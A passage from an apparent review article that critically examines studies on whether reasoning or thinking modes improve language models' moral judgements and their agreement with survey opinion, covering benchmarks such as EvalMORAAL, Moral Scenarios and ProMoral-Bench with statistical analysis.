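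$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25/0.37}{0.25/0.274}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.274}{0.37}} \approx 0.86$$

With one reply instead of an average of five, the average reasoned correlation on the WVS would drop from 0.77 to about 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 for probabilities, though the exact figure depends on the assumed standard deviation. Averaging the replies is fair to the probability score, because log-probabilities read directly from the model have no sampling noise to remove. But EvalMORAAL found the advantage for reasoning using an average of five replies, and a user normally sees one.

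#### Models without log-probabilities

Where a provider gave no log-probabilities, the researchers sampled 20 one-token replies and counted how many matched the target word. They estimated its log-probability as

$$\log \frac{\text{count} + 1}{n + 2}$$

with $n = 20$. Adding 1 to the count avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If neither "right" nor "wrong" appears in the 20 replies, both get $\log(1/22)$, or −3.09, and the difference between them is exactly zero.

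This could happen often, since chat models tend to open a reply with something other than a verdict. Suppose "right" has a probability of 0.01 and "wrong" has 0.001. The true log-probability difference is 2.3, but in about 80% of samples of 20 replies, neither word appears and the estimated difference is zero. If "right" appears once and "wrong" doesn't, the estimate is 0.69. "Morally good" and "morally bad" also begin with the same word, so one token can't distinguish them, and at least two of the ten comparisons contribute nothing.

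An estimate this coarse should normally weaken the correlation with the surveys and so exaggerate the gain from reasoning. Anthropic doesn't release log-probabilities for Claude, so the probability-based score for Claude 3 Opus must come from this procedure. Surprisingly, the model still has the highest probability-based correlation on the WVS.

But the procedure can't explain the overall result. Six of the models have downloadable weights, so the researchers could read their log-probabilities directly. Based on the published figures, these six gained an average of 0.096 on the WVS and 0.190 on Pew, compared with 0.099 and 0.158 for the other 14.

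#### Missing scores

The reasoned scores can also be distorted, because the 150-token limit or the stop at a blank line could cut off a reply before its number. If a search for other number formats also failed, the researchers entered a score of 0. For example, if three of five replies give −0.8 and the other two are cut off and scored as 0, the average is −0.48, which makes strong disapproval look moderate.

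Mohammadi and colleagues plan to report how often this happened in future work. If the share of failures were the same for every question, the scores would shrink evenly and the correlation would change little. If the share varied between questions, it would add noise and probably lower the correlation. The failures are therefore more likely to hide a benefit of reasoning than to create a false one.

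#### Better reasoning and larger gains

If reasoning improves the scores, models that reason better might gain more. EvalMORAAL measures reasoning quality through peer review. Each model's explanations, with the country and topic removed, were judged valid or invalid by the other 19 models. GPT-4o had the highest acceptance rate, at 93.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku the lowest, at 69.2%.

Acceptance rates correlated at 0.74 with the models' reasoned scores on the WVS, but this could be because stronger models both write better explanations and estimate public opinion more accurately. The gain from reasoning is more relevant, and in the published figures it has almost no correlation with the acceptance rate on the WVS. On Pew the correlation is about −0.37, which could be chance with only 20 models.

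The gain also depended little on model size. The five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gained an average of 0.098 on the WVS and 0.171 on Pew, almost exactly the averages for all 20 models, although Mohammadi and colleagues suggested that reasoning helps smaller models most, by making up for their limited capacity. Since neither the model's size nor the quality of its reasoning made much difference to the gain, much of it may come from the change in measurement.

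Reasoning may still have an effect. To test this directly, researchers could ask the model for the number alone, keep the rest of the prompt the same and average five replies. In a second version, they could have the model recall the norms but not reason about them. EvalMORAAL supports using its whole reasoning procedure to predict survey averages, but how much the reasoning contributes will remain unknown until someone runs these tests.

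### What national averages leave out

A correlation of 0.90 may sound as though a model knows how moral opinion varies around the world. But the comparison mixes differences between topics with differences between countries, and a model can do well on the first alone. Suppose a model ignores the country and gives every topic its worldwide average. Its correlation with the survey is then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between topics}}{\text{total variance}}}$$

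If topics account for 81% of the variance in the survey averages, a model that predicts each topic's overall average for every country reaches a correlation of 0.90, about the same as Claude 3 Opus. Its predictions reflect differences between topics, such as stronger objections to theft than to divorce, but no differences between countries. The real share of variance could be lower, but a study should report this baseline before treating a high correlation as evidence of cultural knowledge.

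Ramezani and Xu tested separately whether models' scores reflected which topics countries disagree about. For each topic, they calculated the standard deviation of the national averages and that of the model's scores, then correlated the two. GPT-2 Medium had a correlation of 0.734 on the World Values Survey. GPT-3 had no significant correlation, even though it predicted the averages themselves better than GPT-2 Large did. Its scores implied, for example, that countries disagree more about stealing than about abortion.

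The comparison uses each country's average answer, so it ignores disagreement within a country. In the Pew data, "morally acceptable" counts as +1, "morally unacceptable" as −1, and "not a moral issue" or no answer as 0. If 40% of a country's respondents find gambling acceptable and 60% find it unacceptable, the average is −0.2. If 20% find it unacceptable and the other 80% say it isn't a moral issue, the average is also −0.2. A model score of −0.2 would match both countries exactly, even though 40% of respondents find gambling acceptable in the first and none do in the second.

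Averaging a country's survey answers removes information about how divided its people are, so a higher correlation with those averages can't show whether a model captures that division. Testing this would require comparing the model's answers with the share of people who chose each option.

High correlations can also accompany large errors. Mohammadi and colleagues placed Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro in their top group because each had a correlation of at least 0.85 on the WVS. On a scale from −1 to 1, this group's average error was 0.167 for drinking alcohol and 0.410, about a fifth of the scale, for political violence.

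A high correlation also does not require anything like moral reasoning. When Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2 further on individual survey answers, its correlation on the WVS rose from 0.271 to 0.832 for country–topic combinations left out of the training data. When they left out entire countries instead, it rose from 0.225 to 0.759. The model had learned regularities in the survey, and the training made it worse at matching the moral ratings of English speakers.

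### The gap between Western countries and the rest

In EvalMORAAL, the reasoned scores had an average correlation of 0.82 with public opinion in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. Western Europe and North America had the highest correlations, and sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East had lower ones. The researchers link the gap to a shortage of training data from non-Western regions and to where companies develop AI. These figures come only from reasoned scores, so they don't show whether reasoning narrows or widens the gap.

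Ramezani and Xu had earlier found that GPT-3 and the other models they tested were also more accurate for rich Western countries. Compared with survey responses, GPT-3's scores overstated how acceptable people in other countries found abortion, suicide, wife-beating and political violence. The scores also understated how acceptable people in rich Western countries found homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage. A content moderator using such a model might therefore go against local opinion by tolerating domestic violence in one country and flagging discussion of homosexuality in another.

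A model can be equally accurate in two regions but have a lower correlation with survey averages in one of them, because errors of the same size reduce the correlation more where opinions vary less from topic to topic. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.35 in both regions. If people in one region accept divorce and condemn theft, the survey averages there might have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation would be 0.82. If people in the other region disapprove of nearly every topic, the standard deviation might be only 0.27, and the correlation would be 0.61.

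This example shows only that the gap could arise without any difference in accuracy. Ramezani and Xu found errors that concern particular topics and run in a consistent direction, which suggests that at least part of the gap is real. Reporting each region's average error alongside the correlation would help separate the two explanations. Prompts in local languages would also help, because EvalMORAAL used only English, which may disadvantage some of the multilingual models.

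## Does reasoning first raise accuracy when a moral question has an agreed answer?

When people agree on the answer to a moral question, researchers can measure a model's accuracy by counting how often it gives that answer. Simply asking a model to reason first has raised accuracy by a few percentage points in models with downloadable weights, but has made no consistent difference in stronger commercial ones. Prompts that tell the model what to reason about have had larger effects, with some raising accuracy and others lowering it. Two early studies, from 2022 and 2023, had opposite results.

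### Exceptions to a rule

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, tested whether language models can tell when it is fine to break a rule. Their 148 short cases come from studies in moral psychology and concern three rules: don't cut in line (66 cases), don't interfere with someone else's property (54) and, at an imaginary summer camp, don't cannonball into the pool (28). People in the United States judged each case, and their most common answer is treated as correct. For example, 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without queuing, but only 5% would let a traveller skip the line because a flight leaves in three hours.

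Many of the cases depend on what the rule is for. In some of the pool cases, the camp bans cannonballs because splashing ruins the children's art, and in others because the noise distracts them. A girl who is too small to make a loud sound but still makes a big splash has a good excuse only if the rule is meant to prevent noise. When it was meant to prevent splashing, just 32% of people thought it was OK for her to jump.

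The researchers gave InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, a fixed series of questions called MoralCoT. The questions cover the purpose of the rule, whether breaking it is compatible with that purpose, and who would gain or lose. Each answer stays in the text, and the last question is whether, taking all this into account, it is OK to break the rule. The researchers compared the results with direct answers and with Delphi++, a model trained on almost two million moral judgements.

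| Method | Accuracy (%) | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 60.8 | 46.0 |
| Delphi++ | 62.2 | 58.3 |
| InstructGPT, direct answer | 64.4 | 53.9 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 66.1 | 64.5 |

The F1 score for a verdict is high only if the model finds most of the cases that deserve that verdict and rarely gives it to others. Weighted F1 averages the scores for "yes" and "no", weighting each by how common it is. MoralCoT gained 10.5 points over direct answers on this measure, but only 1.7 points in accuracy, which is two or three cases out of 148.

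The published error rates explain the difference. People allowed the exception in 58 cases and rejected it in 90. Answering directly, InstructGPT allowed about 6 of the 58 and 1 of the 90. With MoralCoT, it allowed about 24 of the 58 and 17 of the 90. The prompt made the model much more likely to allow exceptions, but nearly half of the additional ones it allowed were wrong. This change still raises weighted F1 because the model had almost never said "yes" before.

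Nearly all of the improvement came from queue-cutting, where F1 rose from 42.4 to 62.1. For property damage, F1 hardly changed (70.0 to 70.7). The model's probabilities also matched the share of people who said "yes" less closely than before. Cross-entropy, which penalises confident predictions that don't match the human split, doubled from 1.59 to 3.20.

It isn't clear that the model was reasoning about the purpose of the rules. Jin and colleagues found that InstructGPT did about as well as random guessing on the separate questions about purpose, and clearly better on those about harm. They also didn't compare their prompt with a plain request to think step by step, so the study can't show whether these particular questions mattered. Because the dataset is so small, they didn't set any cases aside for developing the prompt.

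### Two judgements in one question

A year later, *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) found that a plain request to reason lowered accuracy on Moral Scenarios, the 895-question MMLU subject that Llama 2 7B had refused to answer. In one question, the main character speeds on a racetrack in the first scenario and in the suburbs in the second. The model has to classify the character's action in each scenario as clearly wrong or not by ordinary American standards in 2020.

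The options are (a) wrong, wrong; (b) wrong, not wrong; (c) not wrong, wrong; and (d) not wrong, not wrong. To answer correctly, the model has to judge that speeding is fine on a racetrack and wrong in the suburbs, keep the two judgements in order and find the matching letter. A model that makes both judgements correctly but reverses their order will choose (b) and get no credit.

Even without such mix-ups, requiring two correct judgements lowers the score. If a model judges each scenario correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets both right with probability $p^2$. A model that is right 90% of the time on single scenarios would then score 81% on pairs, and a score of 57% on pairs would correspond to about 76% on single scenarios.

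Ma and colleagues tested one model, Google's Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Prompt | One reply | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 57.1 | 54.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 53.2 | 50.0 |
| Thought experiments | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| Five worked examples | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| Five examples with reasoning | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| Five examples with thought experiments | 72.7 | 80.5 |

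Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by about 4 points (35 questions), with or without voting. The difference between two independent scores on a test of this size has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance could account for some of the drop. But *Skin-in-the-Game* (2024) also reports that GPT-4 did worse on the same questions with plain step-by-step prompting than with a direct answer.

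The thought-experiment prompt has five steps. The model first sees the scenarios without the answer options and poses counterfactual questions about them. It then answers the questions, summarises whether the character did something wrong in each scenario, picks the best of several summaries and chooses an option. For the sentence "I cut many of the children's hair last week", the model asked why the character did so and whether the children were happy with the result. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning often used only the information in the sentence. The thought-experiment prompt raised accuracy by 9 to 16 points, depending on which of the other prompts without examples it is compared with.

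Some of the gain may come from how the prompt handles the answer format. It has the model judge each scenario before seeing the options, and it rewords the options at the end. The method also generates several candidate summaries and selects one, while a direct answer gets a single attempt. Ma and colleagues didn't test these changes separately from the counterfactual questions.

#### How much of the difficulty is format?

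Morris (2023), in *MMLU's Moral Scenarios Benchmark Doesn't Measure What You Think it Measures*, asked models about the scenarios one at a time and found that accuracy was 37% better. Some improvement is inevitable, because a single judgement is easier to get right than two. A model that scores 57% on pairs and 76% on single scenarios has raised its score by about a third without judging any scenario better, and a model that guesses would rise from 25% to 50%. A fair comparison would ask about the scenarios separately but count a pair as correct only if both answers are correct.

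Morris's sample was also small. In a later comment, Morris wrote that the difference seemed to disappear with GPT-4, and suggested that the task is hard for weaker models because they have to translate their judgements into letters that have no meaning of their own. If GPT-4 can handle the format but still does worse when it reasons step by step, the format can't fully explain why plain reasoning fails on this test.

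The results with worked examples support the same conclusion. When Ma and colleagues gave Flan-PaLM five examples, adding written reasoning to them raised accuracy from 68.0% to 75.3%. The examples show the format with or without reasoning, so familiarity with the format doesn't explain the gain. The researchers wrote the reasoning themselves. It seems Flan-PaLM could use a good pattern of moral reasoning when given one, but didn't produce one when told only to think step by step.

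Current reasoning-trained models seem to have no published Moral Scenarios scores. AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* records which questions each of 77 models got right, but its data come from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed before reasoning-trained models became common. Madur's comparison of thinking modes doesn't measure accuracy, because its 100 scenarios have no human labels.

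### Twelve open models

Chakraborty and colleagues tested free reasoning on many more models, 12 in all, with 3 to 123 billion parameters. They also tested label-only answers and two structured prompts. With the first, the model must use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of universal values, such as security and self-direction, together with care ethics, which emphasises empathy and duties in relationships. With the second, it must reason from first principles, deriving its verdict from basic definitions and premises.

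In a regression that controls for model and dataset, free reasoning gained 3.6 points over label-only answers, the Schwartz and care ethics prompt 3.7, and first-principles reasoning 7.3. Averaging the accuracies in the appendix gives slightly different overall gains (3.4, 3.7 and 7.1) and shows how they vary between datasets:

| Dataset | Label only (%) | Free reasoning | Schwartz and care ethics | First principles |
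|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 68.5 | +3.9 | +4.5 | +5.3 |
| UniMoral | 63.8 | +1.9 | +3.2 | +5.5 |
| ETHICS (duties) | 59.1 | +4.4 | +2.4 | +8.6 |
| Exceptions to rules | 58.3 | +3.3 | +4.8 | +8.9 |

Free reasoning raised accuracy in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, and the one decline amounted to about one question. The gains were often small. On UniMoral, a set of real-life dilemmas, only two of the models gained more than 2.5 points.

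Naming values and an ethical theory raised average accuracy almost no further than free reasoning did. Accuracy fell below the label-only score in seven combinations of model and dataset, four of them on ETHICS. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, fell from 62.4% to 57.6% on ETHICS. First-principles reasoning fell below the label-only score in only two combinations, both on Value Kaleidoscope.

The datasets also differ in what their labels mean. GPT-4 produced the labels in Value Kaleidoscope and human annotators then validated them, so a higher score there partly means closer agreement with GPT-4. The last dataset in the table is Jin and colleagues' 148 cases, although Chakraborty and colleagues credit it to a different paper. Always answering "no" would score 60.8% on it, and nine of the 12 models scored lower than that when they gave only a label. First-principles reasoning raised the score of Meta's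 Llama 3.3 70B from 56.1% to 72.3%, the largest gain in the study. That is well above 60.8%, so the model must have distinguished good exceptions from bad ones to some extent.

Some of the accuracies for this dataset, such as 64.0% and 67.8%, can't come from scoring one answer to each of the 148 questions. The researchers may have averaged several runs or left out replies without a clear verdict. If they left out replies, that selection could explain part of the gain.

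#### Which models gained most?

The paper states that small and medium-sized models benefit disproportionately from structured prompts, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that larger models, such as Mistral Large and Phi-4, benefit more than smaller ones, such as Llama 3.2 3B. The results in the appendix support neither statement as a general rule. The average gain from first-principles reasoning was 7.4 points for the five small models, 7.0 for the four medium-sized ones and 6.6 for the three large ones.

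Differences within each group are much larger. OLMo-7B gained 11.0 points, the most of any model, while a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family gained 4.4, the least. Llama 3.2 3B gained 4.9, but on ETHICS it stayed between 51% and 54% with every prompt, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better prompt may not help a model that lacks the ability to do the task.

#### Choosing the prompts on the test questions

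The researchers chose both structured prompts by testing alternatives on the same four datasets. They tested all 32 pairings of four value systems with eight ethical theories, as well as six reasoning strategies. The best pairing averaged 62.7%, and one combining moral foundations theory with rule-based ethics averaged 62.3%. With 32 candidates this close together, the best pairing's lead is probably partly due to luck.

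This selection could have exaggerated the gains. However, the researchers chose the prompts using only Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo, and the other ten models still gained 3.7 points from Schwartz and care ethics and 7.0 from first principles, almost as much as the full group. So the prompts don't just suit the two models used to choose them. They may still be particularly suited to these four datasets, and only a test on new questions could rule that out.

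### Ten prompts for stronger models

The February 2026 version of *ProMoral-Bench* provides such a test, with mostly different questions and stronger models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek-V3 model). Newer models have since replaced all four. Two of the benchmark's datasets are useful here. In one, the model labels short scenarios from the everyday-morality part of ETHICS acceptable or unacceptable. In the other, Scruples, it reads longer stories from a Reddit forum and decides whether the author, the other person, everybody or nobody is at fault, or whether there is not enough information to tell.

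The table shows how each prompt changed the average accuracy of the four models, in percentage points, compared with the question alone. The last column gives the average number of tokens per ETHICS question.

| Prompt | ETHICS | Scruples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (accuracy) | 92.2% | 47.3% | 179 |
| Think step by step | −0.6 | −0.5 | 228 |
| Role and what to value | −0.4 | +9.1 | 259 |
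| Five examples | +0.9 | +6.9 | 369 |
| First principles | −1.9 | +7.3 | 560 |
| Five examples with reasoning | +0.6 | +11.6 | 563 |
| Plan, then solve | +0.2 | +5.2 | 804 |
| Named values | −3.8 | +5.4 | 1,354 |
| Answer, then self-correct | −13.4 | −5.6 | 4,194 |
| Thought experiments | −9.9 | −18.4 | 13,775 |

Prompts with worked examples had the highest combined score on the benchmark, 0.802, both with and without reasoning. This score also counts resistance to harmful requests. The role prompt came third at 0.756 and used about half as many tokens. The two longest procedures scored below 0.25.

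The thought-experiment prompt, which had gained Flan-PaLM 9 points on Moral Scenarios, lowered accuracy here for all four models on both datasets. Its earlier success may have depended on Flan-PaLM being a weaker model or on the paired format of that test's questions. This result shows that a gain on one moral test may not carry over to another.

First-principles reasoning, which performed best in Chakraborty and colleagues' study, lowered accuracy on ETHICS for all four models but raised it on Scruples for three of them, by 8 to 15 points. Named values lowered accuracy on ETHICS and raised it on Scruples for all four models.

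#### How much reasoning did the models write?

Adding "Think step by step" to the prompt made little difference, but it also produced little reasoning. For GPT-4.1, it added only 22 tokens per ETHICS question, and some of those were the instruction itself. All the prompts ask for a confidence score and then a label, and GPT-4.1 seems to have given these almost immediately. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of adding that sentence, but it is little evidence of what GPT-4.1 could do with a full chain of thought. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, is trained to reason before it replies, so even its "question only" answers may have followed reasoning that the token counts leave out.

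The role prompt gives the model a role and specifies what to value, but adds no reasoning steps. It raised accuracy on Scruples by 9.1 points, more than first principles, named values or planning did. Examples without reasoning raised it by 6.9 points. Much of the gain on Scruples therefore probably comes from clarifying what the five labels mean and how Reddit users apply them. Claude's accuracy fell by 2.7 points when the researchers gave it examples of only two of the labels, which is consistent with this explanation.

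The closest thing to a test of reasoning is the difference between examples with and without it:

| Model | ETHICS | Scruples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.7 | +3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −2.8 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.3 | +12.7 |
| DeepSeek | +0.5 | −5.7 |

Including reasoning in the examples made little difference to accuracy on ETHICS, apart from a small drop for Claude, but raised it for three of the four models on Scruples. The models may not have written much more in response. On Scruples, Claude wrote an average of 972 tokens when the examples included reasoning, down from 1,165 when they did not. The explanations may have taught Claude how to apply the labels without making it reason at greater length.

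#### How many questions?

The paper describes the benchmark as four datasets with "176 total instances". This is probably the number of experimental conditions, since it equals 11 prompting strategies times four models times four datasets, although the results list only ten strategies. It can't be the number of test questions, because one dataset alone has 200 pairs, and GPT-4.1's scores on ETHICS include both 95.9% and 96.0%, which requires at least 500 questions.

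Sample size is still a problem. The researchers ran each condition once, at a temperature of zero, and give no margins of error. If ETHICS had 1,000 questions, a score near 95% would have a standard error of 0.7 points. GPT-4.1's best prompt beat the question alone by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. On the set of 200 pairs, which tests whether small edits change a verdict correctly, each question changes accuracy by half a point. GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped by 1.5 points on the edited versions with the role prompt and by 2.0 points with step-by-step prompting, a difference of one question.

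The results can't establish which of the leading prompts is best. They are stronger evidence that the two longest procedures are worse, and that structured prompts affect accuracy differently on ETHICS and Scruples, because those differences are larger and mostly recur across models. Prompts that include examples also have an advantage, because the examples come from the same datasets as the test questions.

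### When should reasoning help?

One explanation for the mixed results is that reasoning helps when a model has to combine facts, rules and the interests of several people, and does little when its first answer is already right. The second half of this is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let $a$ be the accuracy of direct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that reasoning fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

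$$f(1-a) - ba$$

If reasoning fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 2% of right ones, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 9 percentage points. A model that starts at 95% loses about 1 point, because it has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to break. At these rates, reasoning lowers accuracy for any model that starts above 91%.

Reasoning first mostly helped more where models started with lower accuracy. In Chakraborty and colleagues' study, first-principles reasoning raised accuracy by almost 9 points on the two datasets where models started below 60%, and by a little over 5 on the other two. In ProMoral-Bench, it lowered accuracy on ETHICS, where the average started at 92%, and raised it on Scruples, where the average started at 47%. Some of the remaining errors on ETHICS may also come from disputable labels that reasoning could not predict.

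But starting accuracy doesn't fully explain when reasoning helps. Free reasoning raised accuracy more on Value Kaleidoscope, where models started highest, than on Jin and colleagues' cases, where they started lowest. Flan-PaLM started at only 57% on Moral Scenarios and still lost accuracy when it reasoned step by step.

There is less evidence that reasoning helps because moral questions require combining considerations. Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT to explain its direct answers and found that it overlooked 38.5% of the people affected. In 79% of the explanations, it quoted the rule without mentioning what was unusual about the case. A prompt that asks who is affected should help with such errors. *Skin-in-the-Game* reports accuracy gains of 16 to 70% on Moral Scenarios from a prompt of this kind, in which the model considers each stakeholder. Imagining the position of the people affected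 and assessing risks contributed most to these gains.

The property cases are evidence against a simple version of the explanation. In one, a stranger offers a man money to damage his neighbour's property. The model has to weigh the payment against the damage, so MoralCoT's questions about gains and losses should have helped, but F1 barely changed. Asking a model to combine several considerations can't help much if it gets them wrong, and InstructGPT was poor at estimating how much people would want to be paid for such damage, especially when the property had sentimental value.

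The comparison between ETHICS and Scruples can't settle the matter either. Scruples has longer stories involving more people, but it also has five labels instead of two and a much lower starting accuracy. Jin and colleagues' cases would allow a cleaner test, since they vary the purpose of a rule and the people affected while keeping the setting similar. If reasoning helps a model combine these considerations, the model should allow more of the 58 good exceptions without allowing more of the 90 bad ones. With MoralCoT, InstructGPT allowed about 18 more good exceptions but also about 16 more bad ones. Chakraborty and colleagues tested newer models on the same cases but reported only overall scores, so their results don't show how many bad exceptions the models allowed.

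## What changes when a model's thinking mode is switched on?

Switching on thinking mode changed between 1% and 9% of a model's moral verdicts in Madur's preprint of May 2026. Madur gave five models the same 100 scenarios in both modes and used the majority verdict from three replies to each scenario in each mode. The scenarios have no agreed answers, so the results can't show whether the changes were improvements.

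Madur, an independent researcher, wrote the scenarios. They consist of 15 trolley problems, 25 cases about values such as loyalty and authority, 10 contemporary dilemmas, 10 pairs that word the same case differently and 10 triplets that vary the people involved. The models also labelled each verdict with the ethical framework behind it, from six options such as utilitarian (judging acts by their outcomes) and deontological (judging them by duties and rules).

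| Model | Reasoning tokens per call | Verdicts changed (95% interval) | Frameworks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% (0 to 3) | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% (2 to 11) | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% (0 to 3) | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% (3 to 14) | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% (4 to 15) | 15% |

Some of these verdicts would probably have changed even if Madur had run the same mode twice. Within one mode, a model's three replies disagreed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. If each reply is "permissible" with probability $p$, three replies disagree with probability $3p(1-p)$, and the majority verdicts from two separate sets of three replies differ at most two thirds as often. A model whose replies disagreed on seven scenarios could therefore change up to about five verdicts, on average, between two identical runs. Running each model twice with thinking off would have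 given a baseline. Madur didn't do this, although the whole experiment cost only about $30.

The same problem affects the framework labels. Madur concludes that thinking changes a model's stated rationale more often than its verdict. But the labels were also less stable than the verdicts within a mode, varying on 4 to 22 scenarios, and they had more ways to change because there were six labels and only two verdicts. The labels also didn't shift in a common direction across models. The share of verdicts that DeepSeek called utilitarian rose from 43% to 48% and GPT-5.5's from 30% to 34%, while the other three models' shares barely changed. None of these shifts is statistically significant. These comparisons also don't establish whether the labels reflect the models' reasoning.

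### Agreement between the models

Madur measures how far the five models agree with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the share of model pairs that disagree about a scenario, and $D_e$ is the share that would disagree if the same verdicts were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. If half of all verdicts are "permissible", shuffled pairs disagree 50% of the time, so models that disagree 11% of the time have an alpha of 0.78. If 90% of verdicts are "permissible", shuffled pairs disagree only 18% of the time, and the same 11% gives an alpha of 0.39.

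Over all the scenarios, alpha was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on. Madur then split the scenarios by how the models had voted with thinking off. All five models agreed on 79 scenarios, and at least one dissented on the other 21. On the 21 disputed scenarios, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with thinking on. Agreement improved on ten of them, worsened on four and stayed the same on seven. The 95% interval for the change in alpha, −0.05 to 0.36, includes zero. A test on the number of agreeing pairs gave a p-value of 0.026, but Madur made about 20 comparisons and says that this result would not remain significant after correcting for them.

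Some of the rise is probably due to chance, because Madur chose the disputed scenarios for their low agreement. Suppose four models always call an act permissible and the fifth is equally likely to call it permissible or impermissible. In half of all runs the fifth model dissents, and the scenario counts as disputed, with 6 of the 10 model pairs in agreement. If the evaluator runs the models again without changing anything, the fifth will join the others half the time. Average agreement rises from 6 pairs to 8 on scenarios that were disputed in the first run, and falls from 10 to 8 on those that were unanimous.

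The selection also limits alpha to about 0.2 for the disputed set with thinking off, because five models that aren't unanimous can have at most 6 agreeing pairs out of 10. There is no such limit with thinking on. An alpha of 0.08 also makes the votes seem more divided than they were. The published average of 5.4 agreeing pairs implies that only one model dissented in about 15 of the 21 scenarios.

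Agreement on the 79 unanimous scenarios could only fall, and four of them became split when the models were thinking. In each of the four, one model differed from the rest, and it was a different model each time. Across all 100 scenarios, pairwise agreement rose from about 90% to 91%. Madur recognises that the perfect agreement on the 79 results from how they were selected, but treats the rise on the other 21 as a real, though uncertain, effect of reasoning. To separate the effect of selection from that of reasoning, an evaluator could pick the disputed scenarios from an extra run with thinking off, or pick scenarios on which people disagree.

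Agreement between models is also a poor guide to which questions are hard. Madur describes the disputed questions as ones philosophers already contest, such as torture in a ticking-bomb case, editing of inherited genes, autonomous weapons and predictive policing. None of these is in the appendix's list of the 21 disputed questions. The list includes pushing a stranger off a footbridge, but also inheritance tax and academic cheating. If the list is right, all five models gave the same verdict on predictive policing and autonomous weapons before thinking was switched on.

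### Does thinking make verdicts fairer?

Each of the ten triplets presents one situation with three different sets of people. Madur counts a triplet as inconsistent if the model's verdict differs among the three. With thinking on, the share of inconsistent triplets fell from 0.30 to 0.10 for DeepSeek and from 0.20 to 0.10 for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. It stayed at 0.10 for Claude and Gemini. Madur calls the reduction substantial and describes thinking mode as "a defensible default" where fairness matters.

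There were ten triplets, though, and the number of inconsistent ones fell by two for DeepSeek and by one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Even if those four changes were the only ones and were independent, all four would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. They aren't independent, because all the models saw the same triplets. The models with the most inconsistent triplets also had the most room to improve by chance.

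A lower figure may not be better, either. In one triplet, the person stealing food from a supermarket is an unemployed parent whose children haven't eaten for two days, a working-class parent whose pay is late, or a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. DeepSeek without thinking excused the two parents and condemned the professional, so this triplet counts as inconsistent. But the three people differ in need as well as class, and most people would probably want a model to treat them differently. The measure also doesn't show which group gets the harsher verdict.

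Studies of social bias outside moral dilemmas have mixed results. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that enabling reasoning weakened stereotyped associations in some model families but not all. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), reasoning models gave less accurate and more biased answers to ambiguous questions than comparable instruction-tuned models. Making the reasoning models skip their thinking hurt their performance. These results suggest that evaluators need to test each model for bias in the mode people will use.

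### Wording and answer format

Thinking didn't make the models in Madur's study more consistent when the same case was reworded. Claude and DeepSeek each went from ten matching pairs out of ten to nine, and the other three models didn't change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found a small improvement in a much larger test. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 versions of personal conflicts from Reddit under several prompt formats, for example with the verdict before or after the explanation. The model's verdicts agreed across formats 67.8% of the time without thinking and 69.2% with it. With 1,200 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain could be chance. A pair of DeepSeek models showed a gain of 2.7 points.

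Thinking can make a model much less prone to answering the form of a question instead of its content. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested this with 20 dilemmas, ten models and 1.35 million calls, varying the question, the order of the options and the labels. The score is 0 for a consistent model and −1 for one that always answers "no" to both questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without thinking. Thinking moved its score 0.70 towards zero, compared with 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5.

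But thinking made GPT-5.4-mini less consistent. Its score was 0.01 with no reasoning, 0.19 at low effort and 0.11 at high effort. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred whichever answer affirmed the statement, even with the wording and order balanced. This preference fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as the effort rose, although the model's score stayed near −0.08 at every level.

These biases make a changed verdict harder to interpret. Huang also estimated the models' underlying stance, on a range from −1 to 1, by having them rate each course of action on graded scales instead of answering yes or no. Opus 5's stance moved by only 0.06 with maximum thinking, although its yes–no score improved by 0.28. Madur asked for a binary judgement in one fixed format, so some of the verdicts that changed (1 to 9%) may also reflect how the models handle the format rather than a different view of the case.

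### How much thinking does a setting produce?

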